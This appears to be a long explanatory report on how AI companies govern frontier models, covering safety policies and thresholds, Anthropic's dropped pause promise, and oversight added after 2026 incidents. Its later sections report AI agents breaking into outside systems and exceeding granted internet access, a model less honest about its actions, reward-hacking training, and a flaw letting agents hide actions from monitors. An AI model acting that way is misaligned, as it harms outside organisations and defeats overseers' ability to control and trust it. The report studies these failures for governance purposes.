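Anthropic does not commit to particular tests. Its experts choose them, weigh the results with other evidence and assess how much risk remains after safeguards. When the company releases a model like this one, it publishes an analysis of the model. It also publishes a broader risk report on its models every three to six months. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether to approve it.

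If the model may have crossed the threshold, it needs protections at least as strong as those Anthropic introduced as ASL-3. The main ones are classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous exchanges. Trusted users, such as some researchers, can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to break its rules, and has controls to prevent theft of the model's weights.

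The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy the model. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The board and the Trust must approve the risk report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors' models already pose. In most cases, then, two people who work for the company make the final decision, which fits Frazier's reading of the prospectus.

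Others can partly check Anthropic's work. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. At least 200 employees receive the full report, so they could notice if the public version left out something important. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but it does not judge whether the decisions were sound.

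### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind do it

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels. A model at the High level could significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover misuse, the automation of AI research, and models that act against their developers' wishes.

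The table compares the three companies' rules on biological weapons. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind columns are based on the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Meaningful help to novices in making known threats | Help to groups with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale |
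| Required response | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Enough safeguards before release, and security during development | Limits on use and protection of the weights |
| Who assesses the evidence | Staff experts | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts |
| Who has the last word | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, though a board committee can halt a release | An internal Google body that reviews the case for safety |

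OpenAI measures how much help a model provides compared with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. These fixed baselines capture gains that build up over successive models. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with the best one already on sale, each might add too little to cross the threshold.

OpenAI is the only one of the three with a board committee that has express power to stop a release, but in April 2025 it reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed possible safeguards but, as the Carnegie Endowment noted, did not assign them to particular thresholds, so the company would choose among them case by case.

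### Thresholds that led to safeguards

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are the clearest case of an if-then commitment producing a safeguard. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build more accurate classifiers, which it needed to meet its own standard. It put the whole standard into practice at what it calls reasonable cost. Anthropic applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, leaving the kind of margin Karnofsky had recommended, in which safeguards apply when a model seems close to the capability threshold.

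In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, also as a precaution. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

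These steps match what the framework calls for at the Critical level, including safeguards before release. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, so the company had just seen what its systems could do and was under pressure to tighten its controls. It might have restricted Astra even without a written threshold. Anthropic's case is better evidence that a threshold can work, because Anthropic built the ASL-3 protections over many months with no comparable incident prompting it.

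### Tests that models outgrow

The best test of whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon would be to give some amateurs the model and others only textbooks and a search engine, then see who succeeds. Nobody can run that experiment safely. Researchers can replace the weapon with a harmless germ that poses similar difficulties, but such studies are slow and expensive. Most tests are much simpler, such as questions about biology.

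The simple tests are easier than making a weapon, so a model that fails them is probably not a good adviser on weapons. Passing doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, because it might know a lot of biology and still be little help when a laboratory experiment goes wrong.

Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer make a strong argument that their biological risk is low, though the tests do not show that the risk is high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

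A company can respond to this uncertainty by adding the safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did. That is sensible when the safeguards are practical, but at higher thresholds they may not be. For the most dangerous models, Anthropic had in mind protection against theft by the world's most capable spy agencies. The research organisation RAND called security that strong "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require government help. If a company cannot provide a safeguard, its only remaining precaution under the original kind of rule is to stop, which is much harder to justify to investors and staff when test results are uncertain.

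### From the 2023 pledge to version 3.0

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic named these AI Safety Levels (ASLs) after the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, which Anthropic hoped to define later.

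Anthropic did not follow every detail of its policy in the first year. In a review published in October 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance.

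Version 2.0, published with that review, extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to as much as six. Instead of choosing tests in advance, Anthropic now had to argue from the evidence that a model was far enough below a threshold. In March 2025, the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.

Anthropic made the next change eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. On 14 May 2025, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who steals the weights. Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from a theft. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it when a stricter standard could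 have delayed a release, and outsiders cannot tell how much the release date influenced the decision.

Anthropic's policy kept its central promise through all these changes. The May 2025 version still opened with what the company called a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In December 2025, METR found that eight of 12 companies, including Anthropic, had policies with conditions for halting development.

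On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the promise. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second list is more demanding, and Anthropic says of it that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a model that crosses its threshold for automating research, but only in two situations:

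- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with new duties to publish information. It must issue the risk reports and keep a public list of safety goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It grades its own progress against these goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

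### Anthropic's reasons and the case against them

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others that a threshold called for action. Anthropic had hoped governments would step in as models became more dangerous, but they moved slowly, and US policy shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Finally, no single company could provide some of the safeguards that the higher levels would need. Anthropic could have defined those levels to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

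The policy itself also includes the argument that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do leading safety research. The same outcome was possible in the earlier model of delay.

Transformer, an AI policy publication, headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The most serious objection is that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close, because a company is most tempted to continue then. Anthropic has kept the promise only for when it is clearly ahead and a delay would harm it least. Every other developer can make the same argument, and if each refuses to pause because the others would not, none will pause, even if all of them would prefer to. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* also draws the opposite conclusion from uncertainty, arguing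 that companies that do not know which safeguards are adequate should stop until they do.

Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It deserves some credit for changing the rule openly and in advance, rather than keeping the promise on paper and breaking it later. But employees, customers and lawmakers may have trusted the company partly because of that promise. The board could remove the promise after consulting the Trust, which had no veto, and people outside the company had no say.

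Anthropic thinks outside bodies would ideally decide whether each developer's safety case is good enough. In saying so, it comes close to conceding that an if-then commitment needs someone other than the company to enforce it, much as INPO needed the NRC.

### The threshold for automated research

The threshold for automated AI research tested the new policy within months. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, each generation could arrive faster than the last, a process called recursive self-improvement. Safeguards and tests might then quickly fall behind. Anthropic changed this threshold repeatedly as its models approached it.

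| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Split it into automating entry-level research and dramatically speeding up progress |
| 10 February 2026 | Found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that this was getting harder to rule out |
| 24 February 2026 | Dropped the general promise to pause |
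| 2 April 2026 | Clarified that progress in AI capabilities had to double, not researchers' productivity |
| 8 July 2026 | Specified that AI's help would not count if overall progress was constant or slowing |
| 10 November 2026 | Announced that it had met the threshold |

Under the current definition, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if AI capabilities are improving at twice the normal rate, or Anthropic expects them to, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic illustrates the second test with a year in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple, a combined ninefold gain. At twice that rate, two such years of progress would fit into one, an 81-fold gain.

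This threshold is no easier to apply than the one for weapons, although it sounds more exact. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than double. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that Zinner (2026) wrote with an AI co-author, reports that METR examined the unredacted version and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports METR's separate estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

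In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not, but Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November that they seemed to have crossed it already.

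Anthropic had narrowed the definition one week before 15 July. It explained that if AI's help only offset a slowdown from other causes, progress might continue at a steady pace rather than accelerate out of control. The change may have been a sincere attempt to describe the danger better. But when an estimate is this close to a threshold, the people who can change the wording have more influence over the result than those who run the tests.

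Outsiders also had limited evidence for checking the result, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster.

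Five days after METR's review, Anthropic disclosed in an update to its prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, more than on what current models had done. Relying on forecasts makes sense because by the time a new model's test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is finished. In an earlier update, Anthropic had admitted that it noticed a previous acceleration only after it happened. But the forecasts are not public, and Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Investors learned of the decision from the prospectus nine days before the shares began trading.

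### What changed when Anthropic met it

Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes ambitious security projects, detailed records of all important AI development work, closer study of how its models behave, and better ways to find jailbreaks. It launched the security projects by April 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months ahead of schedule. The system had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's reward scheme combined. The policy therefore led to some preparation before the threshold, even without a promise to pause. However, Anthropic had picked goals it thought it could reach, and it judged for itself whether it had reached them.

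Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Two promises to delay remained. The first applied only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was close to building such a model, which is hard to obtain because developers keep their most powerful models unreleased for a time. The second applied only if Anthropic knew that every competitor close to building one had strong safeguards.

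Even the outside review requirement may not apply yet. Anthropic must arrange a review if a risk report leaves out important information and covers a model that crosses this threshold. But its November decision was about its pace of progress and future models. A day earlier, it had concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Anthropic had METR review the August report anyway, so it may continue to arrange reviews that aren't required.

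In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but says developers need to slow down enough to get through this period safely. He proposes laws that would require outside testing and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under such a law, Anthropic could still redefine its own threshold, but doing so would not let it exceed the legal limit.

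## Oversight added after crises and incidents

AI companies added much of their oversight after something had gone wrong. Employees revolted, a safety team fell apart, or AI agents accessed computers without permission, and the company announced new rules within days or months. Safety policies, by contrast, tie safeguards to what a model can do, so a company that follows one should act before anybody gets hurt.

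### What a crisis changes

A crisis exposes a gap in oversight that managers had missed or accepted. Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it thought most dangerous, and did not monitor some other work in which models used software tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This saved computing power, and few people had reason to question it until the company's agents attacked Hugging Face.

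A crisis also changes who wins arguments inside the company. Suppose a security team wants to cut a training cluster off from the internet, and researchers object that this will delay their work by a month. Normally the researchers may well win, because the delay is certain and a model escaping is only a possibility. After an escape, the researchers have to justify keeping the connection.

People outside the company then start making demands. Political scientists use the term "policy window" for a short period in which a problem, a ready-made solution and the political will to act coincide. Seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the company's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), used the term in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and called for mandatory national safety rules. Because these windows are short, a company in a crisis tends to adopt a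 plan that someone has already written.

Startups that adopted formal systems after something went wrong had the worst record for being on time, though they may already have been in worse shape. Rules written in a hurry may also fit the last failure too closely. Whether a company's response deals with the cause and lasts therefore matters more than how fast the company responds.

### Google's principles and its nine-day council

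In 2017 Google agreed to work on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Most of its employees learned of the contract in early 2018. By 4 April more than 3,100 of them had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it and to promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In early June, managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

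On 7 June, 64 days after the letter became public, Pichai published a set of AI principles. They listed seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

The principles met only part of the employees' demand. Staff had asked Google to stay out of war altogether, and a ban on weapons does not obviously cover software that labels objects in drone footage. Google's managers also decided what the principles meant, so the only real pressure on them came from the workforce that had forced the issue, and that pressure weakened. In April 2024 the company dismissed dozens of workers after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025, citing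 global competition in AI, it removed the list of banned applications, which had been in place for six years and eight months.

Google's attempt to add outside advice ended much sooner. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outside experts who would meet four times that year to discuss hard questions under the principles, such as facial recognition. Its role was only advisory. Employees objected particularly to Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. More than 2,000 signed a petition to remove her, and another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

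Staff protests had led Google to adopt the principles and then to dissolve the body meant to help apply them. Google could have tried again with different members, but it was not obliged to, and the embarrassment of the first attempt gave it a reason not to.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike left the company. They had led its Superalignment team, which worked on making future AI systems act as their developers intend. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to new products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after creating it (Carrier Management, 2024).

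OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, less than 10 days after the company disbanded its Superalignment team, according to Fortune (2024). The departures from the team were probably not the only cause, since the directors had taken over six months earlier, after the board crisis of November 2023, and the company had just begun training its next frontier model.

The first version of the committee was weak. Its job was to make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. According to OpenAI (2024), four directors, including Altman, led the committee, which also included five senior staff, such as the heads of security and safety systems. Altman was therefore helping to oversee the company he ran, and the staff members were reviewing their own departments. Leike had complained that safety researchers lacked computing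 power, and this arrangement did not give them more.

On 16 September, 111 days after creating the committee, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Altman left it (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*), and so did the staff. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee would receive briefings on the safety tests of major models and, together with the full board, could delay a release until its concerns were addressed. OpenAI presented the change as the committee's own recommendation after its 90-day review. In this case, the hurried first version led to a better one within four months.

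The committee's powers rested on a resolution that the board could rewrite until OpenAI restructured and California's attorney general used his authority over charities to obtain written commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, states that the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to require safeguards, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. This wording implies that the committee already held that power, though OpenAI's 2024 announcement had mentioned only delay.

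The agreement also added protections that the committee had lacked:

- On safety and security issues, directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' money.
- A contract between the business and the foundation gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions.
- The foundation must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.
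- A San Francisco court settles disputes over the agreement.

The attorney general gets notice of changes to the committee's authority but no express veto over them. Even so, Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quotes Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, as saying the deal envisages a "pretty active role" for the committee. OpenAI had announced the committee within days, but it took 17 months to give an outside official a legal stake in the committee's powers.

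Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The testimony appears in a report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring. This testimony is the best public evidence that the committee changes decisions, although nobody outside the company knows which models it delayed or for how long. The report also found no public sign that the committee's part-time members have their own staff. Stokel-Walker notes that the chief executive or his delegate still makes the ordinary release decisions.

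Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, 50 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The timing makes his appointment look reactive, but it also helped meet a deadline. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a promise that within a year at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the company's board. Until Christiano arrived, Kolter was the only such director, and less than two months of that year remained.

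Before joining the committee, Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and tested frontier models for the US government. He remains a government adviser, and the OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in that role.

The committee's best-known power concerns releases, but OpenAI was testing unreleased models when they attacked Hugging Face, so a committee that mainly sees finished models would have stepped in too late. The committee's authority also covers development, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told it about earlier problems in testing.

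### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Anthropic then reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. On 20 September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have.

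By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). None of those organisations had a say in how OpenAI tested its models.

Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, and decided case by case what could resume. On 18 August, 28 days after its disclosure, it announced a broader response. It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August.

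OpenAI also now requires stronger isolation for work that runs untrusted code, and a single breach should no longer be enough to reach the internet. Automated monitors now cover all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for the more capable models, using about 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system flagging something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the work.

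These measures addressed causes of the July attack, since OpenAI had relied too heavily on isolation and monitored too little. But in August OpenAI had only "started implementing" some of the security requirements, and the September incident followed a month later.

This time OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these before resuming, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It also built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The control does not shorten the time people take to decide, which was the weak point in August.

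Anthropic announced its main response on 31 August, 32 days after reporting its incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, paused internal tests for a shorter time, and halted the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. A new automated system blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers using models with reduced safeguards must now agree to Anthropic's practices. By default, they run tests without internet access, check the isolation each time, state clearly what the model may do, and monitor it in real time.

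Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic began this work in April because its Mythos model had become an attractive target for attackers and its staff were using AI agents much more widely, so the work was not part of the response. Most teams had met their goals by early summer. Relative to the capability of its models, Anthropic adopted these measures fairly early.

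The work also missed the danger that materialised. Anthropic acknowledges that it overlooked tests of its models, especially those run by outsiders. This is the kind of problem Wildavsky described, since the company anticipated one set of risks and learned about another from experience. A separate effort may have helped more. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning exercises for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for faults such as rewarding cheating. It suspects that this kind of quality control prevented more serious incidents, but it cannot observe what would have happened otherwise.

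Later delays are harder to classify. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed the first stage of training new frontier models by six weeks and said it made the decision independently of any security incidents.

### Safety cases and outside evaluators

Eight days after the September incident, OpenAI proposed a more lasting change to how it decides whether to train a model. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that these should ideally be safety cases.

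*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Industries where failures kill people have long used safety cases, and some also adopted them in response to accidents. Britain required them for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

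A safety case for a training run might claim that the model cannot do serious harm outside the company. The supporting evidence would show that the isolation holds, that monitors would catch the model if the isolation failed, and that the model rarely tries to escape. Unlike a checklist, which would show only that monitors were running, a safety case lets a reviewer challenge each of these claims separately. For example, if the monitors have caught only the kinds of misbehaviour that staff planted as a test, the second claim is weaker than it looks.

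OpenAI's guidelines would also change who can stop a training run. Several senior people, such as the research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each would have a veto, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The run's leaders would answer in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically. This improves on August's version, which relied on staff to act.

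The proposal has two large limits. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that it covers reinforcement learning but not the use of models inside or outside the company. Also, everyone named as holding a veto works for OpenAI. In Britain's nuclear industry, by contrast, the operator writes the safety case and a regulator assesses it, because people who want to run a plant are rarely the best judges of whether their own safety argument holds. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

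Outside evaluators embedded in a company could supply some of the missing independence, because they have access to its systems and staff and do not depend on a finished report that the company has edited. OpenAI's contracts with such evaluators were still unfinished 80 days after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

A pilot review gives some idea of what such people might find. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's internal systems and reported several new weaknesses in October, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it used, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reports.

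### What was in force by December 2026

The companies had announced a great deal by then, and some of it was already operating.

| Measure | Company | Announced | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| No live internet access in frontier training | OpenAI | After the July attack | In force on 18 November |
| Monitoring of all internal uses with tools | OpenAI | Expanded in stages from August | In force on 18 November |
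| Safety review before a model moves to the next stage | OpenAI | By November | In force on 18 November |
| Safety cases for training | OpenAI | 28 September | Introduced by 18 November |
| Revised Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | 18 August | Promised |
| Embedded outside assessors | OpenAI | By October | Contracts unfinished on 9 October |
| Rules for outside cybersecurity testers | Anthropic | 31 August | In force on 31 August |
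| Independent METR review of its incidents | Anthropic | 31 August | Planned |

Companies first adopted measures they could impose on their own engineers and gave outsiders access last, partly because contracts and confidentiality take time to arrange. But this order also suits the companies, because they can relax rules about their own servers without telling anyone.

OpenAI has at least shown that it will hold back a model. In late September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions, according to news reports quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The company found the problem before release, and no one outside it was harmed. It also gave up less than it might seem, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and OpenAI hoped to train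 new versions from the same base model. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

### Learning from deployment

OpenAI's leaders have long argued that a company learns to make AI safe through iterative deployment, which means deploying models in small steps and correcting what goes wrong. In the company's *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025), this argument depends on abilities growing gradually, so that each model resembles the last and current failures are the best available guide to future ones. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, praised the document's clarity but strongly disagreed with several of its assumptions.

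OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of the method. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that none of the company's tests had caught. They paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. It published this account on 20 July, one day before it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

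Critics answer that OpenAI already had rules for preventing such an attack. Its Preparedness Framework dated from December 2023, and the version in force in July 2026 was 15 months old. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI had intended to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but rated Astra Critical before doing so and worked out the safeguards as it went. The campaign argues that a framework that a company revises after a serious incident "is not serving its intended purpose".

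A defender of trial and error could argue from the same facts that if careful people wrote rules in advance and their rules didn't cover the danger, foresight failed and they had to learn from experience. Anthropic's costly work in April supports this reading quite well. OpenAI's case supports it less, because the company had foreseen that a model might reach the Critical level and had left the details for later. It could have written them in 2025 without waiting for an attack.

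Companies can also learn from experiments that don't harm outsiders. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating, and watched it try to attack other systems in a simulation. The versions of Claude that Anthropic sells did not behave as badly in the same tests. OpenAI's agents found holes in the company's defences while training was paused. These experiments resemble the drills of high-reliability organisations. They do not fully replace experience, though, since Anthropic modelled some of its simulations on the summer's real incidents.

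The September incident provides some support for each side. What OpenAI learned in July did not prevent another failure within about two months, but the second failure was smaller and the company stopped training quickly.

After both failures, people were able to try again. The case for learning from deployment depends on this remaining true, which Christiano (2026) doubts in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He thinks AI systems that do their own research could improve very fast, and that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligent system built without better alignment. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stresses that these are rough personal judgments. Even if these estimates are far too high, a company that relies on correcting its errors after deployment has no way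 to deal with an irreversible one.

OpenAI's leaders now accept part of this. InfoCom reports that Altman and Brockman, the company's president, have argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They want shared standards that would require every developer to prove its safeguards are adequate before its models pass a set capability level. Their proposal does not specify who would enforce the standards.

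## Oversight adopted because of pledges and laws

Unlike a crisis, a pledge or a law sets the date for action in advance, often the same date for companies that differ greatly in age, size and capability. In December 2025, METR counted twelve AI companies with safety policies. Seven of them had published their first policy around a February 2025 deadline, which most of them had accepted nine months earlier.

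### The Seoul pledge and its deadline

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety policies before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Each company also promised to define the level at which it would find severe risks intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Outsiders could easily check whether a company had published its policy on time, but nobody could punish a company that had not.

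In the table, a company's age is the difference between the two calendar years. The last column shows how many of the nine elements METR looks for were in the company's policy in December 2025. These elements include capability thresholds and conditions for halting development.

| Company | Founded | First policy | Age | Timing | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | September 2023 | 2 | Before the pledge | 9 |
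| OpenAI | 2015 | December 2023 | 8 | Before the pledge | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 (as DeepMind) | May 2024 | 14 | Four days before the pledge | 9 |
| Magic | 2022 | July 2024 | 2 | Between pledge and deadline | 7 |
| Naver | 1999 | Mid-2024 | 25 | Between pledge and deadline | 5 |
| Meta | 2004 | February 2025 | 21 | Just before the deadline | 9 |
| Microsoft | 1975 | February 2025 | 50 | Just before the deadline | 9 |
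| G42 | 2018 | February 2025 | 7 | Around the deadline | 9 |
| Amazon | 1994 | February 2025 | 31 | Around the deadline | 8 |
| Cohere | 2019 | February 2025 | 6 | Around the deadline | 4 |
| xAI | 2023 | February 2025 (draft) | 2 | Draft at the deadline, final version after it | 6 |
| Nvidia | 1993 | Early 2025 | 32 | Around the deadline | 5 |

The deadline explains these dates much better than company age does, since Microsoft, at 50, and xAI, at two, published in the same month. A social media company, a chipmaker and a cloud provider had few other shared reasons to write such a document in early 2025, so the pledge probably brought several policies forward. METR's list then gained no new companies for the rest of the year.

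Some of the labels in the table are open to question. Google DeepMind published its policy on 17 May 2024, when its managers probably knew what Google was about to sign in Seoul. xAI met the deadline only nominally, with a draft that covered future models it had not begun to develop, and then missed its own target of May 2025 for a finished version. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, dates xAI's completed policy to 20 August, six months after the Paris summit.

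The number of companies with policies may since have risen to 13. The Future of Life Institute recorded in November 2025 that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai) had published a framework and was implementing it. However, METR lists Zhipu among the signatories without a framework, and another table in the institute's own index lists no policy for it. California's safety law has led companies to publish further documents, but the known examples come from companies already in the table, such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

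### Signatories and laboratories without a policy

Eight of the 20 signatories did not produce the policy they had promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that published nothing similar: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu from China, Inflection AI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi. Of the other two, IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

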